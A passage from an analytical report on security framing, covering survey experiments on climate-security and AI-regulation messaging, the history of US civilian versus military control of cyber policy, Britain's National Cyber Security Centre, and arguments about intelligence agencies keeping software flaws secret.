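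The delay may not have been about protecting secrets, since governments also hold back reports that embarrass them. But treating the subject as a security matter made the delay easier. Anyone can read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, and other scientists can check them. An intelligence assessment belongs to the government that commissioned it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials cut a passage to protect a source or to avoid a political argument. Farmers, food companies and local planners could have used the full findings. The assessment partly failed this test, although it may also have reached ministers who would have ignored another scientific report because it came from the intelligence agencies.

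British politicians continued to use the security argument. Ed Miliband, who had been climate secretary during the Copenhagen summit, made it again in a speech in September 2026, and in November the government appointed a climate security envoy. The case for the post is much the same as Ashton's was in 2009. People who distrust environmental campaigners may listen to generals, and an envoy can carry that message to other capitals. Critics can answer that Britain has already tried this, with an envoy who lasted three years and did not persuade the countries that mattered most. The new envoy also has a harder task in Washington, because the US armed forces, which once supplied the argument's best-known phrase, have stopped studying the problem.

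## Does security language win public support?

The British campaign for climate security assumed that generals could persuade people who distrust environmentalists. Researchers have tested this idea with survey experiments, mostly in the United States. They randomly assign people to read different messages about climate change, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups' answers must come from the messages.

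Security messages rarely increased support for cutting emissions, though they often convinced readers that climate change matters for national security. Some also made conservatives more willing to accept climate science.

### Security compared with other arguments

In December 2010 researchers gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans one of three news articles about climate change. The articles were about 610 words long and had the same structure, but one described dangers to the environment, one to public health and one to national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The security article produced the least hope and the most anger, and the health article did the reverse.

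The researchers also sorted readers by their existing views. The security article angered the "Doubtful" and the "Dismissive", who both lean conservative, more than any other article did, although they were the people it was supposed to win over. The two sentences that angered them most were about national security. One reported that a Pentagon review had called global warming a "key issue". The researchers suspected that these readers felt someone was exploiting a value they cared about. But the security article also drew the most anger from people who were alarmed about climate change, perhaps because of the harm it described. Readers' clicks on sentences cannot show whether anyone changed their mind about policy.

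McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) also measured opinions in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. A control group read a short text about calls to cut emissions. Other groups read the same text plus about 300 words on how cuts would help the economy, national security or public health, or fulfill the Christian duty to care for creation. Half of the texts also included a passage denying climate change.

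Readers of the security argument rated the effect of emissions cuts on national security 1.00 points higher than the control group on a seven-point scale. This is a large effect, but it mainly shows that people accepted the argument they had just read. The gain fell to 0.66 points when the denial passage was added. The security argument did not significantly increase belief in climate change, trust in climate science, awareness of the consequences or support for cutting emissions. Only the economic argument increased support for cuts.

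Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, found that reading a paragraph about security, human rights or climate science did not raise people's average rating of the importance of climate policy by a statistically significant amount. The 1,053 respondents, recruited on the same website in March 2015, were in seven groups of about 150 and gave ratings from 0 to 10. One group read nothing, and its average rating was 7.14. The other groups each read one of the paragraphs, with or without its official source.

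Republicans who read a paragraph that named its source rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The security paragraph cited the Department of Defense, a source that might have reassured them. The drop was largest for the science paragraph, which cited the National Academy of Sciences, so the security theme was probably not the main cause. When Singh and Swanson asked people to rank climate change against five other global issues, they found no evidence that the messages changed Republicans' rankings.

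Other ways of presenting climate policy have also done little to raise support. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a combined 1,664 Americans. They compared the usual argument about reducing climate risks with arguments about economic benefits, stronger communities and health. None of the alternatives reliably changed support for climate policy or willingness to act personally, even among skeptics. Their explanation is that people have already heard many claims about climate change, and that politics and social circles shape people's views more than a single text can. This would also apply to a security argument, which the experiments did not test. Bernauer and McGrath also suspect that many experiments that find no effect go unpublished, which would make the published record look too favorable.

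Health arguments have a somewhat better record than security arguments. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, a review of research from around the world, describes a study in China, Germany, India, the UK and the US in which health and environmental arguments won more support for climate policies than arguments about the economy or migration. The British officials who stressed migration may therefore have chosen one of the weaker arguments.

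### Who delivers the message

The paper on the 2010 experiment raised the possibility that the security article might have failed because nobody credible was making the argument. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this with 1,850 people on Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Everyone read a short appeal for cleaner energy that presented climate change as a threat either to national security or to the environment. The appeal was attributed to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or no particular source.

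Readers rated climate change as a greater security threat when the security appeal came from military leaders than when it had no source. On a five-point scale, the rating was 0.47 points higher among Republicans and 0.28 points higher among Democrats. Support for laws promoting renewable energy rose by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in each party, which could easily be due to chance.

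When Republican leaders made the security appeal, Republicans rated climate research as less politically motivated, by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made it, respondents as a whole became less sure that climate change was happening. The version from climate scientists reduced overall support for the energy laws.

Everyone in this experiment read an appeal, so the experiment cannot show whether talking about security is better than saying nothing. When neither appeal named a source, Republicans' average support for the laws was 4.55 after the security appeal and 4.76 after the environmental one, a gap that could be due to chance. The results for each party are also fragile, because fewer than 60 Republicans, on average, read each version of the security appeal, and Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to count a result as significant.

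In *A call to arms for climate change*, Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) found the largest gains among conservatives. In May 2019 they gave about 1,700 Americans an invented opinion article, attributed to either a climate scientist in *Scientific American* or a serving soldier in *The Military Times*. Under each byline, the article was about either environmental damage or national security. A control group read about the history of baseball.

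Motta and colleagues estimated that 16% of the most conservative respondents in the control group believed humans were causing climate change, compared with 38% of those who read the soldier's article on security. The share who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous rose from 19% to 31%, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Support for four policies, including limits on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards for cars, did not change. The soldier's article on environmental damage also seemed to make conservatives more likely to accept that humans were causing climate change, though the evidence was weaker. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the messenger being a soldier rather than from the subject of security.

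However, *Do Source cues or frames matter* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) found nearly the opposite. Naming the US military as the source generally weakened belief in human-caused climate change among both Democrats and Republicans, while naming the Environmental Protection Agency had a more positive effect. The results may differ because readers trust an individual soldier more than the military as an institution. Motta and colleagues had chosen an ordinary soldier partly because readers might suspect senior officers of political ambitions. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

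### What people take "security" to mean

The word "security" covers several different arguments. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry (2022) attributed some of the inconsistent results to researchers treating these arguments as one. They separated messages about global instability, threats close to home and dependence on energy. The energy dependence message had the strongest effect, but it made Republicans' views of climate change more positive and Democrats' more negative. Opposite shifts like these can leave the national average unchanged even though many people have changed their minds.

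Energy security may work better because it gives people a direct reason to want a particular policy. McCright and colleagues describe a British experiment from 2011 in which an energy security argument increased support for expanding renewable energy. It had no effect on support for energy efficiency rules or aid to developing countries, which are less obviously connected to energy security. The argument could also justify drilling for more oil and gas at home, which might explain why it put off Democrats in the American experiment.

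Most of these experiments also left out opposing arguments. Of those that tested a security message, only McCright and colleagues' included a rebuttal. The rebuttal was less than half as long as the arguments for cutting emissions, but it changed general views of climate change more. McCright and colleagues estimate that it reduced support for emissions cuts by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale among the most conservative respondents and had almost no effect on the most liberal. Motta and colleagues accept that the gains they measured may be too high. They asked their questions immediately after people read the soldier's article, but in ordinary life conservatives might forget the article within days and would also hear politicians play down the danger.

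### Security arguments about AI

No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have made the same comparison for AI by having some people read about it as a national security threat and others read a different argument for regulating it. In the closest study, conducted in May 2024, researchers gave 3,165 Americans either a brief definition of AI alone or the definition and an article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or risks. The articles, which covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. Views of AI may therefore be easier to change than views of climate change, perhaps because people have had less time to form them.

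*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries on how people want AI regulated, which varied whether the AI was used in the workplace, policing or the military. For all three uses, respondents on average favored safety over innovation and international over national regulation. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. This is some evidence that people do not automatically want their government to act alone on military matters, but the researchers did not test security language itself.

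Polls offer weaker evidence because they usually compare support for different policies, not for one policy described in different ways. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and found that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before the release of AI models, while 59% supported federal national security testing of the most capable ones. The word "mandatory" and the different scope of the tests could account for some of this gap. National security testing was more popular with Republicans (65%) than with Democrats (56%), but ordinary safety testing had 72% support in both parties, so the poll gives no sign that advocates of testing need the security label to win over Republicans.

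Security can also be an argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians invoke a race with China to oppose new rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. A voter who sees AI as a national security issue could therefore support either stricter rules or fewer.

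Most voters seem to prefer stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority held this view in April 2026, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar pattern, but a coalition of artists and other creative workers that campaigns on AI paid for the poll it covered.

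RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows broad concern among Americans about keeping an edge over China. In June, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the AI leader. People can want their country to lead and also want its companies to follow rules, so these results are compatible with the others.

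### From opinion to legislation

Even a lasting change in opinion would be weak evidence that security language produces laws or budgets. Survey respondents can tick "strongly support" without giving anything up, whereas a budget takes money from other programs and an emissions law raises some people's costs. Legislators also have little to fear from voters who agree with a policy but vote on other issues. Singh and Swanson cite a 2014 Gallup poll in which Americans ranked climate change among the least worrying of 15 problems.

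AI policy shows how wide the gap between public opinion and law can be. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The federal proposals at the time still differed on whether to require review. Public support was already so high that a more persuasive message to the public would probably have made little difference.

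Public opinion is also a poor guide because voters often don't make the decision. The British campaign mainly targeted foreign governments, and in 2025 a new administration reversed American policy on climate security without first having to change public opinion. None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or budget officials, who may respond differently to a general's warning. A security argument could win funding from a ministry without persuading voters, or persuade conservative voters but fail in a legislature where the affected industries have allies.

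## Who came to control cyber policy in the United States?

American officials accepted in the 1980s that computers were a national security issue, whereas people who called climate change a security threat had to persuade officials that it belonged to national security at all. Since then, officials have argued mostly about which of them should be in charge of cyber policy. The military side consists of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and Cyber Command, a headquarters created in 2010. The civilian side is a changing set of offices in the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House. By law, civilians have kept charge of most non-military networks. But the military has had far more money and more of the skilled people, and the funding gap has widened since 2025.

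### Reagan's directive and the reply from Congress

In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), drawing on Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, recounts that Reagan described the plot to his advisers and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Kaplan writes that Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought.

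Until then, civilians had shared the work. Under a 1977 directive from President Jimmy Carter, the Pentagon protected classified communications and the Commerce Department protected unclassified ones. The National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department laboratory, wrote the standards for civilian agencies' computers.

On 17 September 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the secretary of defense responsible for computer and telecommunications security across the government and named the director of the NSA as "national manager". The director could approve all security standards and equipment, evaluate the weaknesses of government systems and review agencies' security budgets every year. The Bureau of Standards could still issue computer security standards,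 but only if a steering group chaired by the president's national security adviser approved them. A second committee, chaired by an assistant secretary of defense, wrote the detailed policies, and NSA employees ran its secretariat. Besides the steering group's representatives, the committee included fourteen officials, at least half of them from the armed forces or their intelligence agencies.

The directive covered classified information and also "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. Reagan's advisers reasoned that a spy could combine many harmless facts into a secret. But the NSA could inspect another agency's facilities only with permission from that agency's head, and officials could only encourage and assist private companies. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), the GAO, Congress's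 auditor, called the directive a positive step toward a policy for protecting sensitive information.

The objections grew after October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the privacy group EPIC, Poindexter extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government, although the policy's full title mentions only federal systems. The dispute mattered to companies that sold access to scientific and technical databases, because an agency that decides how to protect unclassified information can also influence who may read it.

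Congress took much of this authority back in the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed on 8 January 1988. The act put the Bureau of Standards in charge of security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but it decided whether they suited civilian systems. Agencies had to send their security plans to both bodies for comment. Nobody could use the act to refuse a freedom of information request or to restrict information that was privately owned or in the public domain. Agres (1988), in *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, reported that the act "wrests control of such decisions from the military", and quoted an industry lobbyist who called it "a tremendous step forward".

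Later in 1988 the bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now also works on standards for AI. It had far fewer resources than its legal authority required. *Privacy on the Line*, a 1998 history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, reports that in 1987 the NSA had about 300 people and $40 million for unclassified computer security, while the bureau had 16 people and $1.1 million. In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding that, by EPIC's account, purported to return to the NSA some of the authority Congress had taken away.

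In 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with a White House order that covered only national security systems. NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the law and the new order had "clarified the division of responsibilities". In the Copenhagen School's terms, Congress had partly desecuritized computer security. It accepted that computers needed protection but refused to let a military agency run that protection for the whole government.

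### A secret initiative and a resignation

The senior civilian job in cybersecurity kept moving. In 2003 it moved to the new Department of Homeland Security, according to Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*. Amit Yoran ran a cyber division there and left after about a year, reportedly because he felt the administration was neglecting cybersecurity.

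In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative in a classified directive. Until then, civilian agencies had mostly defended their own networks, with advice from the Department of Homeland Security. The directive made the department responsible for watching for intrusions across all civilian agencies' networks, and the department planned to use NSA technology to block attacks. The directive also created a National Cybersecurity Center inside the department to coordinate the defense of civilian, military and intelligence networks. The public learned the outlines only in 2010, when the Obama administration published a summary. The text of the directive was released in 2014, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for it.

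Homeland Security gained formal authority, but the head of its new center soon said that the NSA was in control. Rod Beckstrom, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur, took the job in March 2008 and resigned on 5 March 2009. In his resignation letter, quoted in EPIC's *Cybersecurity Czar Steps Down, Warns of Growing NSA Influence* (2009), he wrote that "intelligence culture is very different than a network operation or security culture". He also warned that letting one organization monitor all the government's top networks would endanger democracy, and said he had refused to put his center under the NSA. Dark Reading's *U.S. Cybersecurity Director Resigns, Blames NSA* reported that he called the agency's dominance "a bad strategy".

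Shortly before, the new director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, had told Congress that the NSA should take the leading role. He argued that it employed the most talented people but admitted that many Americans distrusted it. Both men had institutional interests to defend. Beckstrom's letter suggests that the NSA was only part of his problem. Dark Reading's *NCSC director Rod Beckstrom also complains of funding issues* reports that his center had received only five weeks of funding, for which he blamed maneuvers in his own department and the White House budget office. The NSA could dominate partly because civilian officials had not funded an alternative.

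His point about culture does not depend on who was to blame for the budget. A spy agency benefits when foreign networks are easy to enter, and those networks often run the same software as American ones. The NSA's influence on encryption standards and its stock of undisclosed software flaws later gave people more reason to worry about this conflict between spying and defense.

### Cyber Command

Three months after Beckstrom resigned, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command. Until then, one military unit had defended the Pentagon's networks and another had planned attacks on foreign ones. In 2008 a computer worm had spread from a flash drive into classified military systems, which persuaded commanders that a single organization needed to do both jobs. The new command began work in May 2010 as part of Strategic Command, the headquarters that also controls nuclear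 weapons. Its first commander was General Keith Alexander, who was already director of the NSA.

Congress voted in 2016 to make Cyber Command a full combatant command, equal in rank to the commands that run wars in a region. The change took effect in May 2018, and its commander has since reported directly to the secretary of defense. That year President Donald Trump relaxed the rules for offensive cyber operations. Under Barack Obama's rules, officials from several departments had to review these operations, and the president had to approve the most serious ones. Trump let the secretary of defense approve many operations. Congress later gave the command powers that normally belong to a service like the Army. U.S. Cyber Command says these include control over training, budgets and acquisition.

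Alexander's two jobs set a pattern that officials call the "dual hat". Supporters say a cyber attack often uses the same access as a spying operation, so one person should decide which matters more. Critics say the arrangement gives one officer too much power and ties the NSA too closely to the military. In December 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, a panel appointed by Obama recommended separating the jobs and allowing a civilian to lead the NSA, but Obama kept the jobs together. Congress later barred the Pentagon from separating them until it could certify that doing so would not harm Cyber Command.

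*Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that General Joshua Rudd led both the NSA and Cyber Command in September 2026. He was reorganizing the NSA around China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Matishak's sources could not yet say how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

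The president and the secretary of defense, both civilians, still direct Cyber Command's operations, and a civilian assistant secretary supervises policy. Katherine Sutton, who holds that post, told a House committee in *CYBERCOM Posture* (2026) that she has authority over the command's organization, equipment and readiness, but not over its operations, which follow the military chain of command. The Pentagon normally runs its forces this way. The arrangement would fail the test of civilian control only if the armed forces also decided how civilian agencies and companies must protect themselves. Reagan's directive came closer to giving them that power than any authority Cyber Command has received since.

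### How officials argued the threat

The best-known study of the language behind these decisions is *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), by the political scientist Lene Hansen and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They argue that computer security has become a distinct field of security with its own three ways of presenting danger.

Hansen and Nissenbaum call the most dramatic kind of cybersecurity argument *hypersecuritization*. A speaker describes a chain of failures in which, for example, hackers shut down a power grid, so that banks cannot process payments, hospitals lose their equipment and order breaks down. Other security arguments also rely on predictions, but cyber scenarios involve many kinds of harm at once. No past attack had caused harm on that scale, so speakers drew comparisons with other events, especially Pearl Harbor. Hansen and Nissenbaum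 say that listeners have little past experience with which to judge such warnings, though they do not claim that the warnings must be exaggerated.

*Everyday security practices* connect the danger to people's own experience. Most people have received a fraudulent email or lost files to a virus, so a distant catastrophe sounds more plausible when an official links it to something familiar. Officials also use this language to ask people to cooperate by choosing better passwords and avoiding suspicious links. They present people as both victims and part of the threat, since one careless employee can let an attacker into a whole network.

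The third, *technification*, presents the subject as a technical one that only experts can understand. Choices about who may monitor a network, or whether companies must pay for better protection, are political, but Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that expert language can make them look neutral. Some deference to computer scientists is still reasonable, because they know things that legislators don't. Hansen and Nissenbaum illustrate all three with the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which flooded the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Some Estonian officials and journalists spoke of cyber war, while other experts doubted that the attacks amounted to it.

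Technification helps explain the contest over US cyber policy. If only experts can judge the danger, the agency that employs the most experts has a strong claim to be in charge. Blair made this argument for the NSA. Much of the agency's evidence is also classified, so outsiders cannot easily check its estimate of the danger.

Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the most famous warning in October 2012, when he told business executives in New York that the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a comparison that was already about twenty years old. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country.

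Critics disputed the warnings about cyber war. Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, serve a purpose and have a political aim, and that no known cyber attack met all three conditions. He classed past attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared the warnings to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, because in both cases officials offered alarming conclusions and kept the evidence secret. They also pointed out that contractors and agencies stood to gain from new spending. Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013) found that in past blackouts, disasters and bombing campaigns, societies seldom collapsed or panicked as the cyber attack scenarios assumed.

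Skierka (2014), in *Cybersecurity*, focused more on how the rhetoric affected institutions. She argued that crime and espionage were much larger problems than military attack, and that police, courts and network operators were better placed to deal with them. She thought governments should not leave decisions about civilian networks mainly to military and intelligence agencies.

Panetta's speech is a rough test of what such language could achieve. He used it to urge Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which would have set voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because it feared the standards would become compulsory. Five weeks after the speech, the bill got 51 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to proceed. Yet in January 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had approved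 a plan to expand Cyber Command from about 900 people to 4,900. The same warnings accompanied both proposals, but only the military one succeeded. It imposed no costs on private companies, and the Pentagon could start on it without a new law.

### The case for relying on the military

The critics wrote before some of the most serious attacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for several days, and drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast. Sutton told Congress that Chinese state hackers, in groups known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had hidden in American infrastructure, which could let China delay military deployments in a war. The Pentagon benefits from such warnings, but civilian agencies and allied governments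 have also published evidence about Volt Typhoon.

These events show that the threat was real, but they do not confirm the doomsday scenarios. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours, and the American fuel shortages lasted days. Lawson's view that societies are resilient has been fairly accurate so far. Rid's definition is less useful for an enemy that enters a water system and waits, because such an intrusion would matter most in a war that has not started.

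The military also had skills that civilian offices lacked. NSA analysts watch foreign hackers at their source and may learn of an attack before its victim does. The agency has recruited mathematicians and engineers for decades, and Homeland Security could not have quickly built a comparable staff, even with a generous budget. Beckstrom himself acknowledged the NSA's importance to intelligence work. The question was whether civilian agencies could use the NSA's knowledge without answering to it, as Congress had intended in 1987.

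But neither side defends most American networks. Private companies own most of the country's infrastructure and write nearly all the software that the government uses. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that many people wrongly believed the Defense Department was responsible for defending all US networks. In the fuel crisis, it was Colonial's managers who decided to close the pipeline and pay the ransom. Afterwards, the Transportation Security Administration, a civilian agency best known for screening airline passengers, issued binding rules for pipeline operators, and in 2022 Congress passed a law to make infrastructure companies report major attacks. About thirty years of talk about an electronic Pearl Harbor had produced little such regulation, so the attack probably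 did more than the talk to bring it about.

### A civilian agency grows and shrinks

Congress gave civilian cyber defense a stronger institution in November 2018, when it turned the Homeland Security directorate that had done the work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The new agency had its own director and a clearer identity than the obscurely named directorate. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws, but it mostly offers private companies and local governments free advice and testing. In early 2021, Congress created a national cyber director in the White House to coordinate the whole effort.

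CISA had support from both parties at first. Trump turned against it in November 2020, when he fired its founding director, Chris Krebs, for publicly affirming that the election had been secure. Republicans also accused the agency of censorship because it had worked against election misinformation. In April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that effectively portrayed Krebs as a threat to national security. His administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress agreed to a smaller cut.

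The CISA and military cyber budgets have since moved in opposite directions. The CISA figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The military figures come from its *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* and from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

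| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | $2.87 billion | $2.61 billion | $2.49 billion |
| Military cyber activities | $14.5 billion (requested) | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Military dollars for each CISA dollar | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The last row exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the military money pays for the Pentagon to protect its own systems. About $7.7 billion of the 2027 request is for cyberspace operations, of which Cyber Command would receive $4.1 billion. Civilian departments also spend money on their own protection, and GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* puts the ten largest budgets at more than $10.2 billion combined, or about 84% of the civilian total. That implies a total of roughly $12 billion, so the military would spend less than twice as much as civilian agencies. Still, Cyber Command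 alone would receive considerably more than CISA, which is supposed to help everyone else protect their systems.

The increase in military cyber spending may also owe less to cyber threats than it seems, because much of it reflects a much larger defense budget. Cyber activities account for about 1.4% of the $1.5 trillion defense request for 2027, compared with about 1% of the 2015 budget, according to Skierka. The comparison is loose because methods of counting have changed.

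CISA's staff has shrunk faster than its budget. Its workforce fell by about a third, from 3,395 people in September 2024 to 2,285 in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration's 2027 request would end the agency's work on election security and eliminate 867 funded positions, leaving 2,865, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is still about 580 more than the number of people CISA employed in March, so the agency could hire even under the proposed cut. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to recruit more than 300 people. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November. The size of the proposed cut was also unclear. CyberScoop found that one White House document put it at $707 million and another implied $361 million, possibly because they used different starting points.

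The losses have affected the people CISA was meant to help. In August 2026 it stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, saying the assessments were redundant. James Lewis, who helped design earlier American cyber policy, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Also in August, Democratic members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the effects of the cuts, because little was known about how the agency had replaced its lost expertise (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Cyber Command has no general mission to defend such utilities, so when CISA withdraws, they are more likely to go without help than to get it from the armed forces.

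This failure differs from the one Beckstrom feared. An elected president and Congress decided the cuts, so civilian control remained formally intact, but CISA, the civilian agency, lost capacity and some of its independence. In *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, Clark and Mannix (2026) reported fears among officials that Trump had compromised the agency. Being treated as a security issue protected CISA no better than it had protected the Pentagon's climate research.

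People also move between the defense and civilian sides. The first two national cyber directors, Chris Inglis and Harry Coker, had been senior NSA officials. In November 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replaced the third, Sean Cairncross, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Davies was a civilian at the Pentagon and had earlier worked in corporate security, but her appointment suggests that presidents often look to the defense world for cyber experience. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to lead CISA. LoSapio was the chief information security officer of Palantir, a software company with large military and intelligence contracts. The Senate held a hearing on his nomination on 19 November.

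### Britain's alternative

Britain deliberately put its public cyber defense body inside an intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It took over responsibilities that had been spread among several bodies, including GCHQ's own information security arm and a national response team in the Cabinet Office. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the merger in a 2015 speech at GCHQ. He complained of an "alphabet soup" of agencies and wanted the new center to draw on GCHQ's expertise. Dennis Blair had made much the same argument for the NSA.

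Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is unusually open for part of a spy agency. Its offices are in central London, far from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. It publishes advice for households and small businesses, helps companies after attacks and gets fraudulent websites taken down. Its 2025 annual review reported 204 "nationally significant" incidents in a year, up from 89 the year before. Ministers in other departments make cyber policy, and civilian regulators enforce the rules for companies.

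GCHQ is also a civilian agency under the foreign secretary, whereas the NSA belongs to the Pentagon and has a serving general as director. Since 2020 Britain has run offensive operations through a separate National Cyber Force, a partnership between GCHQ and the military. This arrangement separates defense from offense more clearly than the American dual hat does, though GCHQ's director still has responsibilities for both.

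On a strict reading, the British arrangement fails the test of civilian control, because an intelligence agency houses the main source of public advice. Beckstrom would probably have objected to it. A company that reports an attack to the center has to trust that GCHQ will not use the information for spying, and the parliamentary committee that oversees GCHQ takes most of its evidence in private. But the center's cyber defenders get direct access to intelligence without competing with a larger agency for it, and their powerful parent organization would probably make them harder to cut than CISA was.

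## Did secrecy and offensive priorities make computer networks less safe?

When an analyst at the NSA or GCHQ finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency must choose between spying and defense. It can tell the manufacturer, who will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign networks. Critics say the agencies have kept too many flaws secret and have sometimes weakened products that everyone depends on.

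The political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty (2014), in *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma*, turned this complaint into a general argument:

1. Commercial software is full of flaws. Companies race to win a market before their rivals do, so they release products quickly and neglect security.
2. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want some of those flaws, for spying and to prepare for future conflicts. They buy flaws as well as finding them, and they sometimes weaken encryption to give themselves a *back door*, a hidden way in.
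3. A flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it, so the agencies keep it secret. Their money also gives other people a reason to sell flaws instead of reporting them, and might even tempt programmers to create some on purpose.
4. Everyone uses the same products. The hole that lets an agency into an enemy's computer also exists in computers at home, and the agency cannot guarantee that criminals won't find it.
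5. States that pursue security in this way therefore make users less safe, and in the end themselves too, because power and water systems have the same weaknesses.

Dunn Cavelty calls this a security dilemma, a term she extends from rival states to a state and its own citizens. In her view, governments cannot have both "a strategically exploitable cyberspace full of vulnerabilities" and a secure one, so they should get flaws fixed, regulate the trade in them and encourage encryption. She also blames the security framing, because the more officials present computer networks as a matter of national defense, the more natural it seems for the military to protect them. The rise of Cyber Command fits this pattern.

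Her evidence that networks were becoming less safe was thin. She relied mainly on the number of official documents about poor security, which agencies have a reason to write when they want bigger budgets. The argument depends most on its fourth step, because if agencies could keep flaws and back doors to themselves, their secrecy would do little to help criminals, though it would still threaten the privacy of the people they spied on.

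### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

The earliest of these disputes was about knowledge of cryptography rather than security flaws. Until the mid-1970s, governments had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed RSA, a practical system for encryption and digital signatures.

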